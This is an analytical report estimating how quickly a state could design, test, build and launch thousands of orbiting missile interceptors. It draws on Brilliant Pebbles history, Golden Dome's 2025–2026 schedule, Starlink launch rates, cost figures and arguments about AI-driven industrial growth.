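The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, which removed the legal obstacle to space-based interceptors. The Missile Defense Agency, the SDI office's successor, planned to put a small test bed of interceptors in orbit. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that by July 2003 the agency had delayed the test bed until at least 2008, although agency officials still said a system of 300 to 600 interceptors was feasible for $50 billion. The test bed never reached orbit.

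The Near Field Infrared Experiment (NFIRE) was a satellite for observing rocket exhaust from close range. Its original design included a projectile that would separate from the satellite and fly towards a burning rocket, but the Missile Defense Agency removed the projectile before launching NFIRE in 2007. The satellite could still collect data that interceptor designers need on what a boosting missile looks like from space, but it could not test an interceptor's approach to one.

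### Did politics stop Brilliant Pebbles?

Supporters of orbital interceptors attribute this history mostly to politics rather than engineering. Baucom attributes the cancellation to opposition in Congress and the Clinton administration's lack of interest. Cooper wrote in January 1993 that the schedule was limited by funding, not technology, and might shrink by up to half with enough money. In 2001 he claimed that, with full funding and no treaty, the first Pebbles could have begun operating as early as 1996.

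Considerable evidence supports them. Neither failed flight revealed a fault in the interceptor. James Carlson, the official who signed the stop-work order, cited budget cuts and regretted ending the work given the progress made. Engineers from the SDI office also used technology developed for Brilliant Pebbles in Clementine, a 1994 Moon probe. Clementine showed that light, cheap components could work in space, though it did not have to intercept a target.

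The 1989 reviews are weaker evidence than they seem. JASON's scientists were judging a concept and its components, and their written report was more guarded than the phrase people remember, "no show-stoppers." The SDI office's chief scientist later told Baucom that the phrase was meant to be too categorical for the press to misconstrue.

Two and a half years after JASON's review, the office still had no flight data on how well the system would work. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) found that the office's estimates rested on computer simulations and many unproven assumptions. According to Baucom's summary of the audit, the simulations covered 40 attack scenarios, and the office planned to replace its assumptions with data from a five-year testing programme. Testing that began in 1992 would have ended in 1997, so Cooper's date of 1996 required either a much earlier start or deployment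 before the tests were finished.

The interceptors were also slower than planned. Lair and colleagues note that most studies of Brilliant Pebbles assumed a speed of 6 km per second. The technology available when Boeing began work in 1987 would have given about 1 km per second, with hopes of 2 km per second in a later prototype. The vehicle lost in October 1992 was designed for 2 km per second. At a third of the assumed speed, a shield would need up to nine times as many satellites. A test vehicle can be slower than the final weapon, and more money might have closed the gap, but it remained when the programme ended.

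In 1993, Cooper expected the system to take another 15 years. If full funding could have halved that time, the system would have been ready around the middle of 2000, about six years after Abrahamson's date of 1994. Earlier budget cuts account for some of those six years, but politics cannot easily explain the rest. Congress killed Brilliant Pebbles, but the programme would probably have missed Abrahamson's date even if Congress had supported it.

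### Golden Dome's schedule

Trump's order of January 2025 required Golden Dome's design to include space-based interceptors. In May 2025 he said the shield should be operational by the end of his term in January 2029, a date that industry experts thought could be too optimistic, according to Reuters' *After Trump feud, role of Musk's SpaceX in Golden Dome missile shield* (2025). The Space Force has committed only to demonstrating an "initial capability" in 2028, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* (2026), which also announced 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion.

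People familiar with the competition gave Bloomberg a more detailed timetable, which appears in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*. The table combines that timetable with the official dates.

| Date | Planned step | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Ground test | People familiar with the programme |
| 2027 | First flight test | People familiar with the programme |
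| 2028 | Second flight test | People familiar with the programme |
| 2028 | Demonstration of an initial capability | Space Force |
| January 2029 | Operational shield | President Trump |
| 2029 | Test against a target | People familiar with the programme |
| 2030 | First possible purchases | People familiar with the programme |

Trump's date comes before the Space Force plans to buy any interceptors, and probably before one has hit a test target. The Space Force said it would demonstrate a capability integrated into the wider Golden Dome system in 2028. That sounds like the last stage of the competition, but Bloomberg's sources put the final demonstration in 2029. Either the Space Force plans something more modest for 2028 or the schedule has already slipped by a year. The Space Force has released no further details, citing security.

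Companies building midcourse interceptors can win prizes of about $60 million for the ground test and $126 million for the first flight, with another $40 million for whichever team flies first. The Space Force may then keep only three of the five midcourse teams. Nobody has published the prize amounts for boost-phase interceptors, on which the shield described here mainly depends.

Guetlein describes four gates. The companies first complete a design and test its components, then build something that can go into space, then prove that it works there, and finally prove that it works as part of Golden Dome. In August 2026 he said that all 12 companies had passed Gate 1 and moved on to Gate 2 (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The same month, Mullick (2026) reported that SpaceX and Northrop Grumman had finished key ground tests.

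By 30 November the Pentagon had removed SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics from the group writing software to control the interceptor network, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. It had also removed Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group developing the technology to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. The reason given was poor performance at the first milestone, which is hard to reconcile with Guetlein's statement that everyone had passed. Perhaps the companies met the minimum standard but then lost on cost, speed or performance, which the Space Force uses to rank them. SpaceX is still competing to build interceptor hardware. A prize competition should drop weak teams early, so the cuts alone are not evidence of delay.

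Golden Dome's first large tests involved no orbital interceptors. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the tests, including one at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026, examined software and the links between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon asked for $1.39 billion for "space-based interceptors" in fiscal 2027, but Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) found that the money would go to a communications network in orbit.

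Guetlein has not promised to buy any interceptors in 2030. He will buy boost-phase interceptors only if industry can make them affordably and at scale, and he told lawmakers in April that he did not yet know whether it could do either. In August he said that he would decide only after the companies had passed all four gates. Trump's order used the word "shall", but the purchase is now conditional, and the first stage is now meant to stop smaller attacks. Golden Dome took less than two years to scale back in this way, while SDI took about seven to make a similar retreat.

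### Which delays could more engineers remove?

More engineering labour, human or artificial, could have eased some of the problems that caused past delays. The SDI office changed its interceptor, its sensors and its mission while it was trying to design the system that joined them. Its reviews of Brilliant Pebbles in 1989 ran from May to December, and a much larger staff of analysts might have compared the same designs in weeks. The programme's data-processing and communications technologies were also weak, and GAO warned in February 1992 that they still faced tremendous technical challenges. Better checking might even have caught the problem with the bolt or the nozzle.

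Flight tests are harder to speed up. Brilliant Pebbles flew three times in 26 months, and Golden Dome's timetable has one major step a year in space from 2027 to 2029. Each test needs a rocket, a target and a test range, and after a failure engineers have to find the cause before flying again. Cheap launches and several competing teams allow more flights than in the 1990s. Simulation can replace some flights, but auditors complained in 1992 that there was no flight data to check the simulations against. A builder could save time by deploying first and testing in orbit, as Brilliant Pebbles' overlapping schedule partly called for, but it would then have a large constellation without knowing whether it worked.

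Schedules for space-based interceptors depend on political support and money as well as engineering. In August 2026 Golden Dome's next tests depended on funding for fiscal 2027, most of which required Congress to pass a separate budget bill. Guetlein's office had by then committed 90% of its money, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The ABM Treaty is no longer an obstacle, but a new president or congressional majority could still end the programme, as political change helped to end Brilliant Pebbles.

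Politics may not slow every builder so much. Brilliant Pebbles lost support when the Soviet Union, the enemy it was designed for, was collapsing. A government that saw a shield as its route to a decisive strategic advantage might pay for it as governments pay for wars, and might not have to answer to a legislator like Senator Nunn. The American record is therefore a poor guide to how long such a government would take to approve and fund the work, but a better guide to how long the engineering takes. Golden Dome, the most recent plan, has a president's personal backing and a dozen companies competing for prizes, yet it still allows five years from the order to the first purchase of an interceptor. Manufacturing and launching the constellation would come after that.

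## How fast can satellites be built and launched today?

Once engineers have a working interceptor, factories must make thousands of copies and rockets must carry them into orbit. The best evidence on how quickly this could happen comes from Starlink, the only existing constellation about as large as a shield would need.

### Starlink and Falcon 9

SpaceX began building Starlink in earnest in late 2019. The constellation passed 11,000 satellites in orbit on 19 August 2026 (Space Daily, *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites*, 2026). By the start of December, nearly 11,200 were working, about 65% of all operational spacecraft (Michael Wall, *A vision of the future*, Space.com, 2026). This took seven years and about 430 flights of Falcon 9, which reuses its first stage but loses its second stage on every flight.

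Falcon 9 flew 132 times in 2024 and a record 165 times in 2025. Of the 2025 flights, 123 were for Starlink. The August 2026 launch carried 24 satellites. At that load, those 123 flights would have put up about 2,950 satellites, so SpaceX's factories must be able to make roughly 3,000 a year.

The pace has since slowed, with 125 Falcon 9 flights in the first eleven months of 2026. November was the first month in four years in which no Falcon 9 carried a Starlink satellite. SpaceX is deliberately flying Falcon 9 less because it is moving Starlink to Starship, its much larger new rocket, and plans to retire Falcon 9.

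No other country comes close to the United States. China made about 90 orbital launches in 2025. Its two planned internet constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, are each supposed to exceed 10,000 satellites, but together they had only a few hundred at the end of that year. If every Chinese launch had carried as much as a Falcon 9, which most Chinese rockets cannot do, China could have put about 2,200 interceptors in orbit that year.

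### The replacement limit

Because satellites wear out, a state that launches P of them a year, each lasting L years, cannot sustain a constellation larger than P × L. If each satellite lasts five years, Starlink's launch rate of 3,000 a year would sustain 15,000. At that lifespan, the Hami constellation of 27,319 interceptors would need 5,464 new ones every year, nearly twice the number of satellites SpaceX launched in 2025.

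Because of this limit, a state that launched 5,464 interceptors a year would finish the Hami constellation in five years, while one that launched 5,000 a year would never get past 25,000. Finishing in two years would take about 13,700 launched a year. Those satellites would also wear out within two years of one another, so the factories would have to repeat that output in years six and seven or let the shield lapse. Early satellite failures would raise the required launch rates.

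SpaceX has not yet had to pay the full cost of replacing its Starlink satellites. Only 57 left orbit in November 2026, according to a Russian report, *«Старлинкопад» продолжается* (2026). At that rate, about 6% of the fleet would leave orbit in a year rather than a fifth, because SpaceX launched nearly half of its satellites in the last two years. A government could similarly finish a shield and not discover the cost of maintaining it until a few years later.

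Satellites that lasted ten years would halve the yearly requirement for Hami to about 2,700. Lair and colleagues considered refuelling interceptors in orbit but doubt it would be worthwhile. It would require thousands of rendezvous and a refuelling port on every interceptor, and other parts would still fail. Higher orbits decay more slowly, but they put the interceptor farther from its target. From an altitude of 1,000 km, an interceptor would have to descend 800 km to reach a missile at 200 km, but its reach in the Hami case is only 640 km.

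### Flights and launch costs

Falcon 9 can carry 17.5 tonnes to low orbit, enough for 24 satellites of 715 kg, the estimated mass for an interceptor that flies at 4 km per second. Launching the Hami constellation would take 1,139 flights, or almost seven years at Falcon 9's record pace of 165 flights a year. Because the satellites last only five years, Falcon 9 could never complete the constellation at that pace. It could sustain at most 19,800 interceptors, and replacements for Hami alone would need 228 flights a year.

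The table applies the same arithmetic to the other cases, with interceptors of the same mass. It assumes Falcon 9 carries nothing else. The last column assumes Starship can lift 100 tonnes, or 139 interceptors.

| Missiles to stop | Satellites | Falcon 9 flights | Time at 165 flights a year | Replacement flights a year | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 survivors at Hami, one shot each | 2,480 | 104 | 8 months | 21 | 18 |
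| 10 survivors at Hami, two shots each | 4,970 | 208 | 15 months | 42 | 36 |
| 16 from one submarine, two shots each | 13,600 | 567 | 3.4 years | 114 | 98 |
| 110 at Hami, one shot each | 27,319 | 1,139 | Never complete | 228 | 197 |
| 230 at Hami and Yumen, one shot each | 41,200 | 1,717 | Never complete | 344 | 297 |

Existing rockets could therefore launch a shield against a few surviving silo missiles in little more than a year, but they could not launch one against a full salvo from Hami.

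SpaceX charges $74 million for a dedicated Falcon 9. At that price, the Hami launches would cost $84 billion and the replacements $17 billion a year. Lair and colleagues also cite a 2024 report that a flight costs SpaceX as little as $15 million, which would lower those figures to $17 billion and $3.4 billion a year. A military customer might pay more than the list price, since reports in 2020 put the Air Force's extra costs at about 50%.

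The 2004 and 2012 designs that CBO revisited in 2025 assumed launch prices of $9,800 to $10,600 per pound, according to Defense News. That is about five times Falcon 9's current list price.

### If Starship works

Starship reached orbit for the first time on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, and released working Starlink satellites, according to Wall's *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). The 15th flight, on 13 November, put up 26 more. The launch tower caught the upper stage the next day after more than 22 hours in flight, according to the Hungarian report *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (Infostart, 2026). A control fault forced SpaceX to send that flight's booster into the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded. SpaceX has reflown boosters of earlier versions but had not yet reflown one of the current version,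 according to *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit* (UA.News, 2026).

SpaceX designed Starship to carry 100 tonnes to orbit, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026). With that payload, the Hami constellation would need 197 flights to launch, then 40 a year, or one every nine days, to replace satellites. At $500 per kg, the price CBO assumed for new heavy rockets, the first 197 flights would cost about $10 billion.

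These figures assume that weight, not space, limits the load. The current Starship has room for about 60 of the newest Starlink satellites, which are bulky. An interceptor satellite is mostly rocket and should pack more tightly, but if only 60 fit on each flight, the Hami constellation would need 456 flights.

Forty flights a year is far below Elon Musk's target of more than 10,000 by 2030 but well above the present pace. Starship's first two flights to orbit were 46 days apart, a rate of about eight a year. Fully loaded flights at that rate would sustain about 5,600 interceptors. SpaceX put Starship delays at the top of its list of risks to investors, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

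The shield would also compete with SpaceX's own satellites for Starship launches. Musk wants about 100,000 of the new Starlink satellites, which would take nearly 1,700 Starship flights, and a million more satellites for data centres in orbit. For this reason, Lair and colleagues assumed that Starship would not be available for interceptors. A government that considered the shield vital could overrule SpaceX's priorities, so their assumption fits an ordinary programme better than a crash programme.

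Starship would also make it easier to use the 1,835 kg satellites with faster interceptors. Covering Hami would take only 12,452 of them. Falcon 9 could carry nine at a time and would need 1,384 flights, while Starship could carry 54 and would need 231. Factories would have to make about 2,500 satellites a year instead of 5,464. SpaceX launched more than 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025.

### Why Starlink is a misleading model

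An interceptor satellite weighs about as much as a second-generation Starlink satellite, but only its 205 kg lifejacket resembles an ordinary satellite. The other 510 kg is the booster and the fuelled kill vehicle.

The main obstacle is making thousands of separate motors, seekers and thruster sets every year. The existing homeland defence has 44 interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026), although it has been in service since 2004. The amount of propellant is a smaller problem, because the boosters for 5,464 interceptors would together weigh about 2,270 tonnes, as much as 63 Minuteman III missiles, the ICBMs that the United States keeps in silos.

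SpaceX also finds out quickly when a Starlink satellite is faulty, because the satellite stops carrying traffic, and it can then change the next batch. An interceptor with a defective motor might sit in orbit for years, and nobody would discover the defect until the interceptor had to fire. A builder could test a sample by firing them at targets, but testing even 1% of the yearly output for Hami would mean 55 tests a year, while Golden Dome's timetable includes roughly one a year.

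No factory makes space-based interceptors yet, although companies are preparing. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) gives the example of Voyager Technologies, which has bought firms that make radiation-resistant electronics and solid-fuel rockets.

An optimistic proposal in Aerospace America reduces the number of launches needed by making the interceptors very light. Each 750 kg carrier would hold six interceptors and each Falcon 9 would hold 21 carriers, so 13 launches would deploy almost 1,700 interceptors. The proposal cites military research on small rockets and light kill vehicles as evidence that this is possible. But even if the carrier weighed nothing, each interceptor could weigh no more than 125 kg. David Wright estimates that a fuelled kill vehicle would weigh 95 kg, which would leave at most 30 kg for a booster that should weigh 415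 kg. The launch count is correct, but interceptors that light could not reach a boosting missile unless engineers found a much lighter way to steer them.

### What one interceptor would cost

Estimates of the unit price differ by a factor of more than 40. The table lists the main ones in roughly current dollars, with the yearly cost of the 5,464 replacements that Hami would need.

| Basis of the estimate | Price each | Yearly replacements for Hami |
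|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Pebbles, interceptor and lifejacket only (1991) | $1.3 million | $7 billion |
| Brilliant Pebbles, with management and other fees (1991) | $3.4 million | $19 billion |
| Booz Allen's Brilliant Swarms, including development | Under $12 million | Up to $66 billion |
| CBO, including launch at $500 per kg (2026) | $22 million | $120 billion |
| SM-3 Block IIA, fiscal 2027 purchase | $29.9 million | $163 billion |
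| Kill vehicle for the ground-based system | About $60 million | $328 billion |

The two lowest cost figures come from a design that never reached production, and spacecraft that were actually built have cost far more. Clementine, the Moon probe built with Brilliant Pebbles technology, cost about $91 million in today's money, and NFIRE, the satellite that lost its projectile, cost at least $113 million. Both were nearly one-offs, so their prices are weak evidence of what the thousandth copy would cost.

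The SM-3 Block IIA is the best existing comparison for an orbital interceptor, although its price includes stages the interceptor would not need and leaves out the lifejacket. Rounds bought before fiscal 2025 cost about $27 million each, and the price has been rising.

Mass production would lower these prices. As a rule of thumb in aerospace, each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by about 15%. If the 100th interceptor cost $30 million, the 27,000th would cost about $8 million. Reaching $1.3 million would require a 32% cut at every doubling, which would be exceptional for a weapon of this kind. A price of several million dollars therefore seems plausible for a very large order. At $8 million each, the Hami replacements would cost about $44 billion a year.

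### What a crash programme could change

For the smaller shields, the slowest step is now proving a kill vehicle and then building the factories for it, rather than launching. Falcon 9 could launch interceptors faster than anyone could make them, because nobody makes them today. Once the factories are built, a shortage of rockets would matter only for the largest shields, and a working Starship would probably remove it.

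The Second World War gives a sense of how quickly a determined government can expand production. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Interceptor production would start from a much lower base, since the Pentagon was ordering only about a dozen SM-3 Block IIAs a year until recently. Going from 12 to 5,464 takes almost nine doublings. But a state that built new factories designed for thousands of interceptors would not have to start at 12, just as SpaceX did not expand an existing satellite line to make Starlink.

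The wartime surge also relied on an established aircraft industry and mostly on designs that already flew. The B-29 bomber is a closer parallel because it was new and complicated. The Army ordered prototypes in 1940 and large numbers of production aircraft before the first prototype flew in September 1942. Engineers were still correcting serious faults when the bomber entered combat in June 1944. Even with wartime money and a willingness to build before testing, it took nearly four years to get from the prototype order to combat.

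A crash programme today could start production before testing finished, pay several companies to build competing lines, take over most of Falcon 9's flights, and stop SpaceX from retiring the rocket. Each would shorten the time between a successful test and a full constellation. But workers would still have to learn to build the seekers and motors reliably, and if flight tests revealed a serious fault late, thousands of satellites would have wasted part of their five-year lives.

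Without such emergency measures, the later stages might take about four years, judging by Starlink. SpaceX needed about that long to reach 5,000 satellites, the number required for two shots at each of ten surviving missiles at Hami. If Golden Dome's interceptors passed their first test against a target in 2029 as planned and production then grew as fast as Starlink's, a shield of that size would be in orbit around 2033.

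## How far could AI shorten the build-out?

The estimate of 5,000 interceptors in orbit by around 2033 assumes that people do most of the engineering and factory work. If AI took over that work, the shield might come sooner. The largest claims come from writers who expect an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows fast once AI and robots do the work, including building more robots.

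### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They expect three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise each of them in real time, and other AI systems would reorganise factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms already have that lead over others. The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. The product is 12, which they round to 10. They give no date,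 but they think this stage could come quickly because it needs no new machines.

The threefold gain for firms looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts that models the same process, uses data on American factories in its third part. A plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and better management and technology could close only about a third of such gaps. That implies a gain of roughly a sixth. The two figures may not be comparable, because the smaller one is based on machines and materials as well as labour. But a builder like SpaceX is probably among the top firms already, so it would have less to gain than the average company.

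In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and factories full of robots build more such factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double:

- American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note misprints both figures as billions.) If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four.
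- A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers would do six times as much, worth $240,000. At a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

The estimate in the main text is about a year, although one passage in the appendix gives "a few years". The last doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

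The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence for this speed is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated living things can reproduce quickly, but not when anyone could build such machines. A state trying to finish a shield in the 2030s could not plan on having them.

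### How fast a whole economy could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a better-grounded estimate of the second stage. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases the article on the same calculations as the series. He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on the equipment each industry needs. He then calculates the fastest an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and every industry used its output to expand.

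The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of 1.1 years with free labour and today's factories and working hours. The estimate is 1.2 years after adding the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays, and assuming plants run around the clock. It rises to about 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output. These estimates assume no new technology beyond full automation. The third part allows more efficient methods that exist now or existed in the past, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

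Construction delays limit growth more as it gets faster. Suppose factories make new factories at a rate a, and each takes a time τ to build before it can produce anything. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

Doubling a factory's productivity doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but with a two-year delay, raising productivity a from 1 to 2 per year raises the growth rate g only from 0.43 to 0.60 per year, or about 40%.

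The real economy would also need time to change, because it has many shops and offices but few makers of machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, the best single measure of the economy's size, would take four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second time. All these periods start when AI and robots can do every job in industry, and Binder considers current systems far from that point.

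A shield would not need an economy twice the size, however. The 5,464 replacement satellites that the Hami constellation would need each year would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, as much as 2,600 family cars. The hard part is making seekers and rocket motors that work, which depends little on total steel or electricity production. A larger economy would mainly make the shield easier to pay for. The first years of the boom might even slow the build-out, since Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods to rise.

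Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's essay series, describes thousands of interceptors per opposing missile if an industrial explosion happens. If those interceptors were in orbit, even 1,000 for each of Russia's 522 missiles would mean 522,000 satellites. Launching them would take about 3,750 full Starship flights, then 750 a year for replacements. Aschenbrenner expects growth rates in the tens of percent a year, which is slower than Binder's maximum. At 30% a year, an economy takes 2.6 years to double. An economy that had already doubled many times could build as many interceptors as he imagines, but that is little evidence of what could be built in the first five years.

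### Would hardware become ten times cheaper?

Pimpale's claim of a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware is more modest, because it relies on automating intellectual work and doesn't require robots. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% of spending at one and 48% at the other. Sales, legal, finance and other overheads take 21 to 22% at each. Producing what they sell takes the remaining 51% and 31%, respectively.

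If AI did all the research and overhead work for free, costs would fall to 51% of their present level at the first company and 31% at the second, making their products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by 80% at the first company and 68% at the second. Even the two- to threefold figure is optimistic, because research budgets also cover propellant, test sites and hardware.

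Pimpale has a reasonable answer to part of this. Production costs include the salaries of manufacturing, quality and test engineers, and the price of bought components includes the suppliers' own research and overheads. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to measure which way they are pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If AI could remove half of production costs as well, hardware would become four to six times cheaper. He expects larger savings in defence, where security clearances and compliance paperwork add to the cost.

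But star trackers are expensive largely because companies make few of them and must recover the cost of design and testing from those few sales. A shield would need thousands, and ordinary mass production would spread those costs without any help from AI. That alone might bring the price of an interceptor down to about $8 million. Some of AI's savings would come from cutting the same design costs, so the two reductions can't be multiplied together.

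In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his case, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. That is about a tenth of the 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles and less than a hundredth of CBO's $22 million. Launching a 715 kg satellite at $500 per kg would cost about $360,000, more than his total price per interceptor. His figure therefore requires a much lighter interceptor or much cheaper launch, as well as cheaper manufacturing.

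AI could plausibly shorten the build-out by a factor of two to three if it can do nearly all the office work, and perhaps by a factor of four to six if it also transforms the suppliers. A tenfold reduction would need robots on the production line or a very different design.

### Ten times faster design

AI could shorten some parts of the build-out more than others. Thousands of AI systems can work at once on designs, simulations, software, contracts, and the documents that certify a part as safe to fly. Other steps have to happen in order. Flight tests have to follow one another, and each has to wait for a free test range. Workers have to finish factories, including the propellant plants for solid-fuel motors, before production can start, and each motor has to cure after casting.

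If a fraction p of a project's time can go s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Speeding up one stage of a project can save no more time than that stage takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a hypothetical shield needs three years of design and paperwork, two of flight tests, two to build and equip the factories, and three to make and launch the satellites, for a total of ten years. If AI made the design and paperwork ten times faster, that stage would take about four months and the total would fall to 7.3 years, making the whole project about 1.4 times faster. Even if that stage took no time at all, the project would still take seven years.

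Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit even an infinitely capable AI, and that launch rates and production lines, not design, determine how long it would take to field a shield. He allows three to five years for construction.

It is harder to say how much the other seven years could shrink. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that expects a century of technological progress within a decade, argues that abundant AI researchers would learn far more from each experiment. They could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best test and studying its data. Interceptors might then need fewer test flights, with more instruments on each. But the paper concedes in a footnote that its case is no longer clear if researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments.

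Most large factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days by one account and ten months by another. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews could build even faster. The third part describes physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to harden and the time a new chip plant needs before most of its chips work. Interceptor factories would probably face a similar delay, since new production lines make many defective parts at first.

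The builder could also save time without AI by constructing the factories during the flight tests. In the example, this would cut another two years, leaving 5.3. As with Brilliant Pebbles, the risk is that a flaw shows up late. AI would help indirectly, because better simulations would make such a flaw less likely and faster redesign would make it cheaper to fix.

Governments add delays of their own. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that testing a new system, writing it into military doctrine and adapting the bureaucracy take far longer than the technical advance. A state in a hurry could skip some of these steps, but it would then depend on a shield its forces had hardly practised using.

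### The weak-link objection

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which treats the economy as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, the scarcest task limits total output, however much there is of everything else. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

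Suppose machines could do a set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. With σ below one, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti put work that a person could do remotely on a computer at about a third of American output. With their value of σ = 0.3, automating all of it would raise output by only about 18%. With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. The paper is preliminary, and it uses ChatGPT's answers to work out which tasks machines took over in the past, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

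Binder replies that displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. The two calculations differ mainly because the 18% figure holds the remaining work at its present level. If all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80%.

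Binder's reply is strong for the economy as a whole, at least over a decade or more. Many of the jobs that machines can't do, such as caring for children, don't affect how fast a country can make steel. The reply is weaker for a shield with a deadline. Displaced accountants could learn to assemble rocket motors, but extra workers would not shorten a satellite's first test flight.

The same disagreement affects forecasts of when good enough AI engineers would arrive. Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes this possibility seriously, but points out that steady progress in fields such as computer hardware has needed ever more research labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for AI research from data on four leading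 companies. In the version that allows for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, σ was about zero, so extra researchers would be of little use without more computers. The paper adds that this limit would loosen if researchers could learn enough from small experiments.

### AI in hardware and robotics in 2026

By 2026 AI had changed software much more than hardware. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Pimpale describes the same generation of models as poor at physical reasoning, with weak visual abilities and frequent errors. He calls automated hardware design "more speculative" than automated software or electronics. He blames the models' weaknesses on a lack of training data, which companies could commission if they thought it worthwhile. Some have started to do so, and Anthropic is training its models on electrical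 engineering.

Robots are improving from a low base. Binder writes that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models can run robot arms and fly drones. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder argues that the hardware is good enough and that the missing part is control, which AI is getting better at. This is plausible, since surgeons and divers have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. But aligning an infrared seeker is much harder than folding laundry. Robots are also scarce, as Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made as of 2025.

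The evidence is thinnest for space manufacturing. Pimpale and Binder both argue from costs and trends, and neither gives an example of a rocket motor, seeker or satellite that AI has already made faster or cheaper to build.

### Three build-out times

The table estimates how long a determined state would need to put about 5,000 interceptors in orbit. By the simple formula, that is enough for two shots at each of ten missiles surviving at Hami. The estimates run from the decision to build and assume the state starts with roughly the technology the United States had when Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025. They are judgements based on the evidence above, not model results.

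| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, simulation and paperwork | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Flight tests and repairs | 18 months | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Factory work left after the tests | None | 1 year | 2 years |
| Making and launching 5,000 interceptors | 15 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| **Total** | **3 years** | **6 years** | **11 years** |

The fast case, which takes three years, assumes that AI can do nearly all the engineering and that robots or AI-directed workers can run a new production line well from the start. The builder flies a test every three months, builds the factories during testing and finds no serious flaw. It then makes 4,000 interceptors a year, more than SpaceX's yearly output of Starlink satellites, and launches them on Falcon 9 at its record pace or on a few dozen Starships. No existing AI could do this work, so the three years could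 not begin until such systems arrived.

In the middle case, AI does most of the design work but speeds up testing and construction only a little. Some factory work overlaps with the tests, and production reaches 2,500 a year, close to the number of Starlink satellites launched in 2025. This case seems the most reasonable guess for a state that starts in the early 2030s with much better AI than today's but few capable robots.

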